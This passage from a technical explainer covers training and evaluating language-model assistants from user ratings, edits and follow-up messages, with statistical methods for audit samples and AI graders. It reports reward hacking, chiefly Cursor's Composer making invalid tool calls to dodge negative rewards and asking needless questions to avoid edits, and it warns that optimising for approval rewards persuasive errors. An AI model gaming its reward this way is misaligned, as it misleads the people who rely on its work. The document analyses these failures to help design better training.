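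Ratings also expose failures that the developers never thought to test. Suppose a new release breaks the account lookup and turns 5,000 correct replies into errors that customers notice. Thumbs-downs would rise from 595 to about 1,090 per 100,000 replies, far more than chance could explain. A test set written before the release might include no affected requests, and an AI grader without access to the accounts could find every reply plausible. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports experiments with written feedback in which AI graders often preferred an inferior revision to one that had fixed the user's problem.

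For some qualities, the user's reaction is the best evidence available. Whether an explanation is clear or a refusal sounds rude depends largely on how customers receive it, and an expert can only guess at that. But training on these reactions can also reward believable mistakes. Han and colleagues suggest optimising for hearts only among replies that already score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two rewards together. The billing company could first discard candidate replies that contradict the refund policy or the customer's account, then use predicted ratings to choose among the rest. This would exclude a charming reply with the wrong refund window, provided the check used the current policy.

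## Learning from users' replies, edits and acceptances

A thumbs-down shows that a customer disliked a reply, and her next message may explain why. If the billing assistant calls the second charge a temporary authorisation and she answers "No, both payments have already left my account", the developers know which claim she disputes and can check it. An edit can provide even more. If support agents review the assistant's drafts before sending them, and one agent changes "30 days" to "14 days", the corrected draft is an expected answer, produced during ordinary work by someone who can check the policy page and the customer's account.

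Developers can treat a user's edit to a model's draft as a target for supervised fine-tuning, as a preference for the edited text over the draft, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) prove in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that these options have different trade-offs, depending on the user, the data and the kind of model. In both domains they tested, combining all three worked better than any one alone.

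Coding assistants also record whether a programmer accepts each suggestion. These records don't show why the programmer accepted or rejected it, but they cover nearly every suggestion, whereas only 1.5 per cent of the billing replies have a rating.

### What people write after a reply

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts users' messages into five kinds of feedback, using categories from earlier work by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend.

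| Kind of follow-up | Billing example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I'm asking why there are two charges, not when they'll go through." | What the customer meant |
| Correction | "The refund window is 14 days now, not 30." | A possible expected answer |
| Complaint without correction | "That's not right." | A sign of an error, but not its location |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure? What is an authorisation?" | A gap or a doubtful claim |
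| Praise | "Thanks, that explains it." | Evidence that she believed the reply |

Other messages contain no feedback, such as the question about changing the card on file that followed the double-charge reply.

Feedback is common in conversations that continue. Liu and colleagues annotated 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT models, and found feedback in 30 of the 34 users' second messages. Most of the feedback was negative. When given complete conversations, GPT-4o-mini detected only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models would probably do much better, but a company should still check its classifier against some hand-labelled messages before training on the results.

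Praise needs particular care as a training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Rewarding a billing assistant for thanks could similarly teach it to grant refunds it should refuse.

### Self-distillation from the next message

A language model can often correct its reply once the user's objection is in its prompt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns this ability into a training signal. Its method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), needs no ratings, reward model or stronger teacher.

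It starts with a request $x$, including the earlier conversation, the reply $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The model computes the probability of each token in $y$ given $x$, as usual. The developers then add $o$ to the prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as guidance, and the model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write a new reply. If $p_i$ is the first probability of the $i$-th token and $q_i$ the second, the token's advantage is the change in its log-probability:

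$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose that after "The second charge is a", the billing assistant gives "temporary" a probability of 0.8 and "duplicate" 0.2. With the customer's objection in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage of "temporary" is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes that word less likely. The words before it have advantages near zero because the objection barely changes their probabilities. A thumbs-down would have counted equally against every word in the reply.

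The same update can be written as a loss that pulls the model towards its own revised probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta)=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\right)$$

Here $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the model with the user's message in its prompt, held fixed during the update. For the two words in the example, the loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.9), or about 1.4. It falls to zero when the model gives the revised probabilities without the message in its prompt. If the model being trained wrote the replies, the loss and the advantages lead to the same update on average.

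The instruction in the prompt is essential. In an appendix, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the model as a Bayesian reasoner and show that, under idealised assumptions that also cover users, the method raises the user's unobserved reward. But the same reasoning, applied to a real complaint, might have the opposite result. The objection "both payments have already left my account" is most likely to follow a reply about an authorisation, so it is evidence that the reply mentioned one, and the probability of "temporary" would rise. SDPO works only if the model treats the message as advice for a better answer, which may explain why it is less reliable with weaker models.

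Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use the Bayesian version deliberately. They train a model to produce each logged reply given the request and the feedback $c$ that the reply received. Its ideal distribution is

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

where $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the chance that the reply draws that feedback. In use, developers put praise in the prompt, and the model writes a reply of the kind that earns it. This avoids reducing comments to numbers, which can give the same score to a reply that is correct but wordy and to one that is concise but full of typos. In pilot experiments, the method matched or beat GRPO. For the billing assistant, though, asking for a reply that would earn "Thanks, that explains it" also asks for believable mistakes.

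### Results on WildChat

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of about 3 per cent of WildChat that favours conversations with visible feedback. These conversations provided about 50,000 replies that were followed by another message. The researchers then repeated the training on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
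|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains for the selected conversations are consistent but small. The rise on IFEval, where programs check the replies, amounts to about six of its 541 prompts. AI graders scored AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, didn't change.

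SDPO raised Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 46.1, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the logged replies lowered it to 18.9. The replies were poor training targets because older GPT models had written them and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. However, SDPO also lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics and coding score from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suspect that smaller models can't interpret the user's message reliably enough.

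SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who preferred short, casual explanations, Qwen3-4B's replies won more than 85 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model's after 50 interactions. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. The grader had instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so the experiment shows only that the style changed. Users with bad intentions could also exploit this adaptability, because SDPO can't distinguish a legitimate correction from an attempt to steer the model. For example, if customers keep insisting that the refund window is 60 days, the model could eventually learn to say so.

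Errors that users don't mention are also a problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated messages usually produce advantages near zero, which protects the model from noise, but that the advantages are sometimes slightly positive, especially on tokens the model was unsure about. Training on the message from the customer who believed the authorisation story and went on to ask about her card would therefore leave the mistake uncorrected or slightly reinforce it.

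### Facts the assistant didn't have

A user's follow-up, like a later payment record, can contain facts the assistant didn't have when it replied. If a customer objects that a charge is a duplicate, training on that objection may therefore teach the assistant to call the next customer's charge a duplicate without checking.

*CARE* (2026), a training method for customer-service agents, separates the information the agent had at each point from what people learned afterwards. It traces a confirmed failure to the first wrong decision and constructs a verified repair for it. The model then trains on its own outputs at that decision, with a copy of itself, given the later information, as the teacher. The method doesn't correct later turns, because an agent that had made the right decision would never have reached them.

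In the double-charge conversation, the assistant should have looked up the charge before explaining it. The customer's objection helps locate the failure, but the correction has to come from another source.

### Separating corrections from preferences

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a customer writes: "The refund window is 14 days now, not 30. A shorter answer would be nice. And how do I change my card?" SDPO puts the whole message in the prompt, so training may shorten the assistant's replies to all customers.

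Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a selective method called SLIFT. The original model splits each message into separate points and gives each one a label. If $\mathcal{V}(x)$ is the set of all fully valid replies to the request, the labels are:

- Fix, if every reply in $\mathcal{V}(x)$ has the property the user asks for, such as the correct refund window.
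- Spec, if only some of them have it, such as brevity.
- Null, if the point gives no reliable guidance for the original request, such as the question about the card.

SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights on the same underlying model. The "Generalist" learns from Fix points through a version of SDPO. At each position in a logged reply, let $p^G$ be the Generalist's next-token distribution, $p^H$ the original model's distribution with the Fix points in its prompt, and $p^B$ its distribution without them. The loss, averaged over positions, is

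$$\mathrm{KL}(p^G\,\|\,p^H)+\lambda_B\,\mathrm{KL}(p^G\,\|\,p^B)$$

The added term discourages changes that the correction doesn't call for, but it also weakens the correction. At a single position, the best distribution is proportional to $(p^H)^{1/(1+\lambda_B)}(p^B)^{\lambda_B/(1+\lambda_B)}$. With $\lambda_B=1$, the probability of "temporary" in the earlier example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 rather than 0.1.

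The Specialist learns from Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's reply, then either approves the reply or writes instructions that the Generalist follows to revise it. A request for brevity can therefore affect similar cases without changing every reply. Null points lead to no update for or against the requested content.

On MemoryBench, a benchmark where a language model plays the user, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for SDPO. Much of this advantage came from the Specialist, which adds a step whenever the model answers. The Generalist alone, which is easier to compare with SDPO, reached 51.9. The pattern was the same with Ministral3-14B, except that SDPO scored slightly below the untrained model.

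Li and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples of real feedback. Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score barely changed. The Specialist accounted for most of both gains, though it changed only about one reply in eight. Sending Spec points to the Generalist instead lowered the scores by 2.1 points on IFEval and 1.7 on AlpacaEval, which supports keeping the two separate.

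Simulated users also made feedback look more useful than it is. An AI annotator judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, diagnostic and actionable. The feedback met all four criteria in 97.0 per cent of simulated cases and 50.4 per cent of real ones. In the real data, fewer than one point in five was a Fix.

The labels depend on whether the original model has the facts right, which limits SLIFT for billing. If the model's figure for the window is 30 days, it may treat the correct figure of 14 as a conflict and label it Null, or accept a customer's invented 60 days as a Fix. It would need the current policy in its prompt to judge either claim.

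### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of feedback improves a model. They collected requests whose original replies had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new replies, one from the request alone and the other from the request, the old reply and the user's complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short, hand-written questions, and on 500 longer requests from WildBench.

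| Source and model | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

LMSYS is another collection of real chats. Using the complaints raised MT-Bench scores in three of the four cases but lowered WildBench scores in all four. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints, instead of random ones, didn't help on WildBench either.

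Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow WildBench requests less closely because those requests are already clear. This is plausible given how they built the training data. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, the training example pairs the original request with a vegan recipe. The model therefore learns to add requirements that the request doesn't state.

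Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback is more useful than such tests suggest and that AI graders miss much of the benefit. They asked a large model, Gemini-3-Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, both with and without seeing the user's feedback. A stronger model judged whether each revision resolved the user's complaint. Feedback raised the resolution rate from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the small one.

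The same grader also compared the two revisions of each reply, one made with feedback and one without. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the grader should always have chosen it, but it did so in 34 per cent of these cases for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to a bias towards polished style, since the revisions made without feedback had more changes to tone and formatting and fewer to content.

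They also found that a model is worse at judging corrections to errors it can't fix without feedback. Gemini-3-Flash compared pairs of revisions written by the small model, where only one revision in each pair fixed a known error. It chose the correct revision 88 per cent of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, but only 72 per cent of the time when it had needed feedback. An AI grader may therefore be weakest on the errors where customers' feedback would help most.

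The results on real conversations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the judge measured resolution against the same feedback that one of the two revisions had used. If a user asked for a shorter answer, for example, only one revision was written with that request available. The increase from 70 to 89 per cent therefore partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

The judge's verdicts were also unreliable on this data. On 63 usable examples, its agreement with human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be low despite frequent agreement if nearly all cases have the same verdict. The judge's errors also make the 34 and 54 per cent less reliable, because the judge selected the cases in which the grader was supposedly wrong and may have been mistaken about some of them.

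The experiments with artificial errors are better evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers and introduced one flaw into each, for example by deleting a crucial step or reversing a condition. The judge's agreement with people was 0.81. Even vague complaints helped the small model, which repaired 49 per cent of the flaws on its own, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what was wrong, and 81 per cent when given the fix. Feedback raised the large model's repair rate from 86 to 96 per cent. When only one answer was repaired, the grader picked it just 55 per cent of the time.

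None of these experiments trained a model, so they contradict Liu and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. A complaint can help repair the reply it refers to without teaching the model anything useful for other requests. AI graders scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks and may have undervalued some improvements, but I doubt this explains a 20-point drop on WildBench. Liu and colleagues' models are also old. The gains from SDPO on WildChat suggest that the training method matters, since SDPO adjusts the reply where the user's message bears on it instead of training the model to imitate a full rewrite.

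### Training on accepted code

Companies that make coding assistants have trained on user behavior at a much larger scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the system that suggests a programmer's next change in the code editor Cursor. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing Tab. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

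$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The policy gradient needs data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects its results every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is relative, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. They still benefited, because they had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss.

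The definition of a rejection also matters. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open re-creation of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. A programmer who has stepped away from the keyboard is therefore recorded as rejecting the suggestion, just like one who disagrees with it.

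GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate can favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also measures how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports a 20 per cent increase. This measure can favour long suggestions, because they offer more characters to keep. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning favoured length and filled the code with unnecessary comments until the developers added a penalty.

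GitHub uses an AI grader to supply the training reward for a related feature that predicts a programmer's next edit, and measures acceptance only in A/B tests. The feature's November release showed 24.5 per cent fewer suggestions and raised the acceptance rate by 26.5 per cent. If both changes are relative, programmers accepted about 4 per cent fewer suggestions in total. Acceptance is a more independent check because it is not part of the reward, though GitHub still chooses releases partly by the acceptance rate.

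Edits are informative only if the log records them in enough detail. GitHub first trained a code-editing model on pull requests, finished code changes submitted for review. The model tended to avoid changing unfinished code and did worse than one without the training. Pull requests omit the intermediate steps and rarely show when the right choice was to leave the code alone. Training on recordings of volunteers at work gave better results. A billing company that stored only the final version of each email would have a similar problem, because it couldn't tell what the support agent had changed.

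### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Cursor has extended its training to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In A/B tests, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 per cent less often. The post gives no margins of error.

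Composer learned to exploit the reward in two ways. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task, which avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

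In both cases, the model had found an unintended way to get the zero reward that Cursor Tab earns for showing nothing. Showing nothing is often right for code suggestions, but a customer with a duplicate charge needs an answer. If the billing company ignored conversations that the assistant handed to a colleague, the assistant could learn to hand over every difficult case.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users trying to finish their work notice it. This is convincing for a broken tool call, but much less so for a subtle bug that stays in the code for months while the edit counts as a success.

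### Corrections to check before training

Users don't correct every error, and some of their corrections apply only to them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether negative feedback should change the answer for everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9 per cent of cases as ones where it should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86 per cent of its classifications in a sample of 165. In billing, "the refund window is 14 days" could apply to every customer on the same plan, while "I've already sent you the receipt" applies to one.

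Even a general correction can be wrong. For example, a customer who remembers an old price may tell the assistant that the current price is wrong. Before training on a correction, the company should check it against the current policy or the customer's account records. Corrections it can't verify are still useful for choosing which replies an expert should examine.

Support agents' edits are more reliable than customers' messages, but an agent may leave a draft unchanged because she missed an error. Suppose agents review 1,000 drafts, of which 80 are wrong, and they correct 48. If they leave every correct draft alone, they accept 952, including 32 with errors. Training on the accepted drafts would remove only the errors that agents catch. Agents will miss more when they are short of time, and they may read drafts less carefully as the assistant improves. The company could ask a second agent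 to check a random sample of accepted drafts without telling her that a colleague has approved them.

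## Measuring improvement when most of the data has no answers

The company can estimate how often accepted drafts are right by having a second agent check a random sample of them. It needs a similar check for every update to the billing assistant. Approval, agreement between sampled outputs and an AI grader's scores can all rise while accuracy falls, so a rise in the signal used for training is weak evidence that the training worked.

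### Why a rising reward proves little

Under the usual KL-penalised objective, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Let $s=1/\beta$ be the strength of training, and let $q$ be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one. Differentiating the averages under this policy gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{Var}(r),\qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}(q,r)$$

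Because a variance is never negative, stronger training never lowers the average reward, whatever the reward measures. But accuracy rises only while the current model's correct replies tend to get higher rewards than its wrong ones, and training can reverse that tendency.

Suppose 80 per cent of the assistant's replies are right and score 0.8, 19 per cent are plainly wrong and score 0.3, and 1 per cent are wrong but so persuasive that they score 1.

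| Training strength $s$ | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 17% |

At first, training mainly removes the plainly wrong replies. Once few of those are left, it mostly replaces right replies with persuasive wrong ones. A developer who had only the reward column would choose the last row, where five replies in six are wrong. Models trained on their own majority votes collapsed in much the same way. To notice when training starts making the replies worse, the developer has to know, for at least some of them, whether they are right.

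### The audit sample

An audit sample is a small random sample of production data to which experts have added correct answers, so it includes errors that nobody complained about.

Suppose experts check 400 billing replies and find 320 right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $\hat p$ as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{400}}=0.02$$

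The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the accuracy is 80 per cent, plus or minus 3.9 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy for about 95 of every 100 samples. The width of the interval hardly depends on the size of the log, but halving the width takes four times as many labels.

The formula assumes that each example is drawn independently. On the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. If the billing company drew 100 conversations and labelled four replies in each, with a correlation of 0.5 between replies in the same conversation, its interval would widen from 3.9 to 6.2 points. Drawing single replies at random from the whole log avoids most of this problem.

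The interval covers only the luck of the draw, not mistakes that the experts share.

### Combining expert labels with an AI grader

An AI grader could judge all 100,000 replies for much less than expert labels cost, but its errors don't average out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using scores from a language model. The resulting intervals were very narrow, and they contained the true difference in human scores only about 30 per cent of the time, when they should have done so 95 per cent of the time.

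Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses the audit sample to correct the grader. With $f$ for the grader's verdict and $Y$ for the expert's, both 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j-f(x_j)\right)$$

The first term averages the grader's verdicts over the $N$ replies in the log. The other adds the mean difference between expert and grader on the $n$ audited replies. Suppose the grader passes 90 per cent of the log and gives these verdicts on the audit sample:

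| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, according to the expert | 312 | 8 | 320 |
| Wrong, according to the expert | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The mean difference is (8 − 48)/400, or −10 points, so the estimate is 80 per cent. Its 95 per cent interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}=\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{400}+\frac{0.09}{100{,}000}}\approx \pm 3.5 \text{ points}$$

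Experts alone would need about 490 labels for the same precision. The grader reduces the number needed because its results help correct for an unusually easy or hard audit sample. If the grader had passed 90 per cent of the audited replies but only 88 per cent of the log, the audit sample would probably be a little easier than average, and the estimate would fall to 78 per cent.

A refinement called *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) weights the grader's verdicts to make the interval as narrow as possible. Here the best weight is about 0.66, which narrows the interval to 3.4 points, the precision that about 530 labels, rather than 400, would give without the grader. A useless grader would get a weight of zero, leaving the ordinary audit estimate.

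The company doesn't need to grade the whole log either. With 10,000 grader verdicts instead of 100,000, the unweighted interval would still be about 3.6 points. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a product search test with 30 labelled queries, in which 3,000 queries judged by a language model gave nearly the same precision as 60,000.

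The correction is valid only if the audited replies come from the same population as the rest and were not used to develop the grader. If the developers tuned the grader's prompt on the audit sample, the grader would make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the correction would be too small. The interval also relies on a normal approximation. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, tests based on that approximation could produce too many false positives when there were few labels.

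### How few labels a grader can save

The reduction in the number of labels needed depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a grader reduces this number by a fraction $\rho^2$, provided there are many more graded replies than labelled ones. In the billing audit $\rho^2$ is 0.25, so the grader reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter.

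Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this saving has a ceiling. Let $b$ be the accuracy of the model under evaluation and $a$ the share of its replies on which the grader agrees with the experts. Their theorem is

$$\text{if } 0.5\le a\le b,\ \text{ then }\ \rho^2\le\tfrac12\ \text{ and }\ \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}\le 2$$

The last fraction is the most a grader can multiply the value of each expert label. So a grader that is no better at judging than the model is at answering can make 400 labels worth at most 800, however many replies it judges. The theorem covers unbiased estimates that use randomly drawn, right-or-wrong verdicts but not the content of the requests.

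A short proof uses $R$, the chance that a reply is right given the grader's verdict on it. Under the theorem's condition, no way of guessing correctness from the verdict is more accurate than always guessing "right", which succeeds with probability $b$. The quantity $R^2+(1-R)^2$ is at most the chance that the best guess is correct, so the average of this quantity is at most $b$. That average equals $1-2(1-\rho^2)\,b(1-b)$, and rearranging the inequality gives $1/(1-\rho^2)\le 2b\le 2$.

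The billing grader doesn't meet the condition, because it agrees with the experts on 86 per cent of replies and the assistant is right on only 80. For a grader that makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1, Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit of $2/\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, so the limit is about 2.9, but the actual factor is only 1.33. Agreement of 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that passed every reply would reach 80 per cent and provide no information.

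In the experiments on the knowledge test MMLU, the factor with right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded 2 only when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Graders have improved greatly since then, but so have the models they judge.

The limit matters less when checking is easier than answering. Suppose the company gives its grader the payment records, and the grader then passes only 8 of the 80 wrong replies while still failing 8 right ones. The correlation rises to 0.875, and the 400 labels become as useful as about 1,700 labels. Giving the grader better access to the facts would therefore save far more labels than collecting extra verdicts from the unchanged grader.

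### Why a new version needs its own labels

A grader's error rates may change from one version of the assistant to the next, because training can make wrong replies more persuasive. The billing grader passed 97.5 per cent of the earlier version's right replies and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. If it passes 95 per cent of a new version's replies, and those rates still hold, the accuracy $\theta$ must satisfy $0.975\,\theta+0.6\,(1-\theta)=0.95$, which gives 93 per cent. But if the grader now passes every right reply and 75 per cent of wrong ones, the same pass rate corresponds to an accuracy of 80 per cent, which is no improvement on the earlier version.

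Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where using the same correction for two models reversed their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the grader, and the intervals excluded zero. Separate labels for each model, combined with the weighted method, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points. The graders could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so their grades gave even the better method little information.

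A grader's bias can also depend on how good the model is. Dorner and colleagues show that if every binary classifier in a set is right wherever the grader is right, and in some other cases too, then ranking the classifiers by agreement with the grader exactly reverses their true order, because each additional correct answer counts as a disagreement. Real graders are less extreme, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that they also failed to prefer replies that had fixed an error.

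### Detecting a rise from 80 to 84 per cent

Before paying for labels, the company should calculate how many it needs. Suppose it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 84 per cent, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and a separate random sample for each version. The standard formula, which Chen and colleagues extend to prediction-powered estimates, is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[0.80\times0.20+0.84\times0.16\right]}{0.04^2}\approx 1{,}445$$

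The comparison requires 1,445 labels for each version, or 2,890 in total. With 400 for each, the chance of detecting the improvement is only about 31 per cent. A grader whose scores have a squared correlation of 0.25 with the labels for both versions would reduce the requirement to about 1,080 labels each.

Having both versions answer the same requests reduces the number of requests needed by much more. Some requests are hard for any version, and comparing the versions request by request removes that shared variation. Suppose the update changes 7 per cent of the replies from wrong to right and 3 per cent from right to wrong. The variance of the difference on one request is then $0.10-0.04^2=0.0984$. With this value in place of the bracket in the formula, the company needs about 483 requests. With 400 requests, the chance of detecting the improvement is about 72 per cent. Miller recommends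 pairing for this reason, as do Gao and colleagues.

Pairing requires the company to replay old requests with the account records as they were at the time. The company can compare the next reply in each conversation, but not how the customer would have answered that reply.

### Estimating a new version's ratings from old logs

A company may also want to predict how customers would rate a new version before any of them use it. Inverse propensity scoring does this by reweighting the old log. Each logged reply $y_i$ has a rating $r_i$, which is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 otherwise, and counts in proportion to how much more likely the new version is to write it:

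$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

On average, the old probabilities cancel, leaving the rate the new version would get on the same requests. This works only if the old version had some chance of writing every reply the new one might write.

Suppose a customer asks about a double charge. The old version explains it as a temporary authorisation 80 per cent of the time and offers a refund case 20 per cent of the time. For the new version, the figures are 40 and 60 per cent, so the weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for authorisation replies and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for refund replies. If users give a thumbs up to 1 per cent of authorisation replies and 3 per cent of refund replies, the old version's rate is 1.4 per cent and the estimate for the new one is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 3, or 2.2 per cent.

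Real replies contain many tokens, and a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the new version makes every token of a 200-token reply 2 per cent more likely, the reply counts 52 times. At 1,000 tokens, it counts about 400 million times. A few replies then determine the estimate. As a rough model, if the logarithms of the token ratios varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100,000 logged replies would be worth about 13,500 replies at 200 tokens each, and fewer than five at 1,000 tokens.

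Developers can cap the weights, but this biases the estimate towards the old version's results, so the method is most useful for small updates and short outputs, such as a ticket's category. Rentschler and Roberts clip the same ratio during training, where they use it to help the model learn from replies that a slightly earlier version wrote.

The weights correct for which replies the old version wrote, but not for which customers chose to rate them. In principle, developers could also divide each rating by the customer's probability of giving one, but they can't determine that probability from the log. They therefore can't tell from the estimate of 2.2 per cent whether the refund replies satisfy more customers or merely make satisfied customers more likely to press the button.

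### What a randomised test adds

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns customers to the old or the new version. Apart from the version, the two groups differ only by chance, so a difference in ratings too large to be due to chance is an effect of the update. Comparing this month's ratings with last month's can't show that the update caused a difference, because the requests and the customers may have changed too.

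An A/B test establishes an effect only on what it measures. The update that raised approval from 61 to 83 per cent by making 4,000 obvious errors believable would do very well in an A/B test, and the rise would be a real effect of the update. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update also looked good in its A/B test, and Meta's correlation of 0.95 was with heart reactions, not accuracy.

The test can also miss harms that take time to appear. If customers are told to wait five days for a charge to disappear, a three-day test will end before they find out that it is still there.

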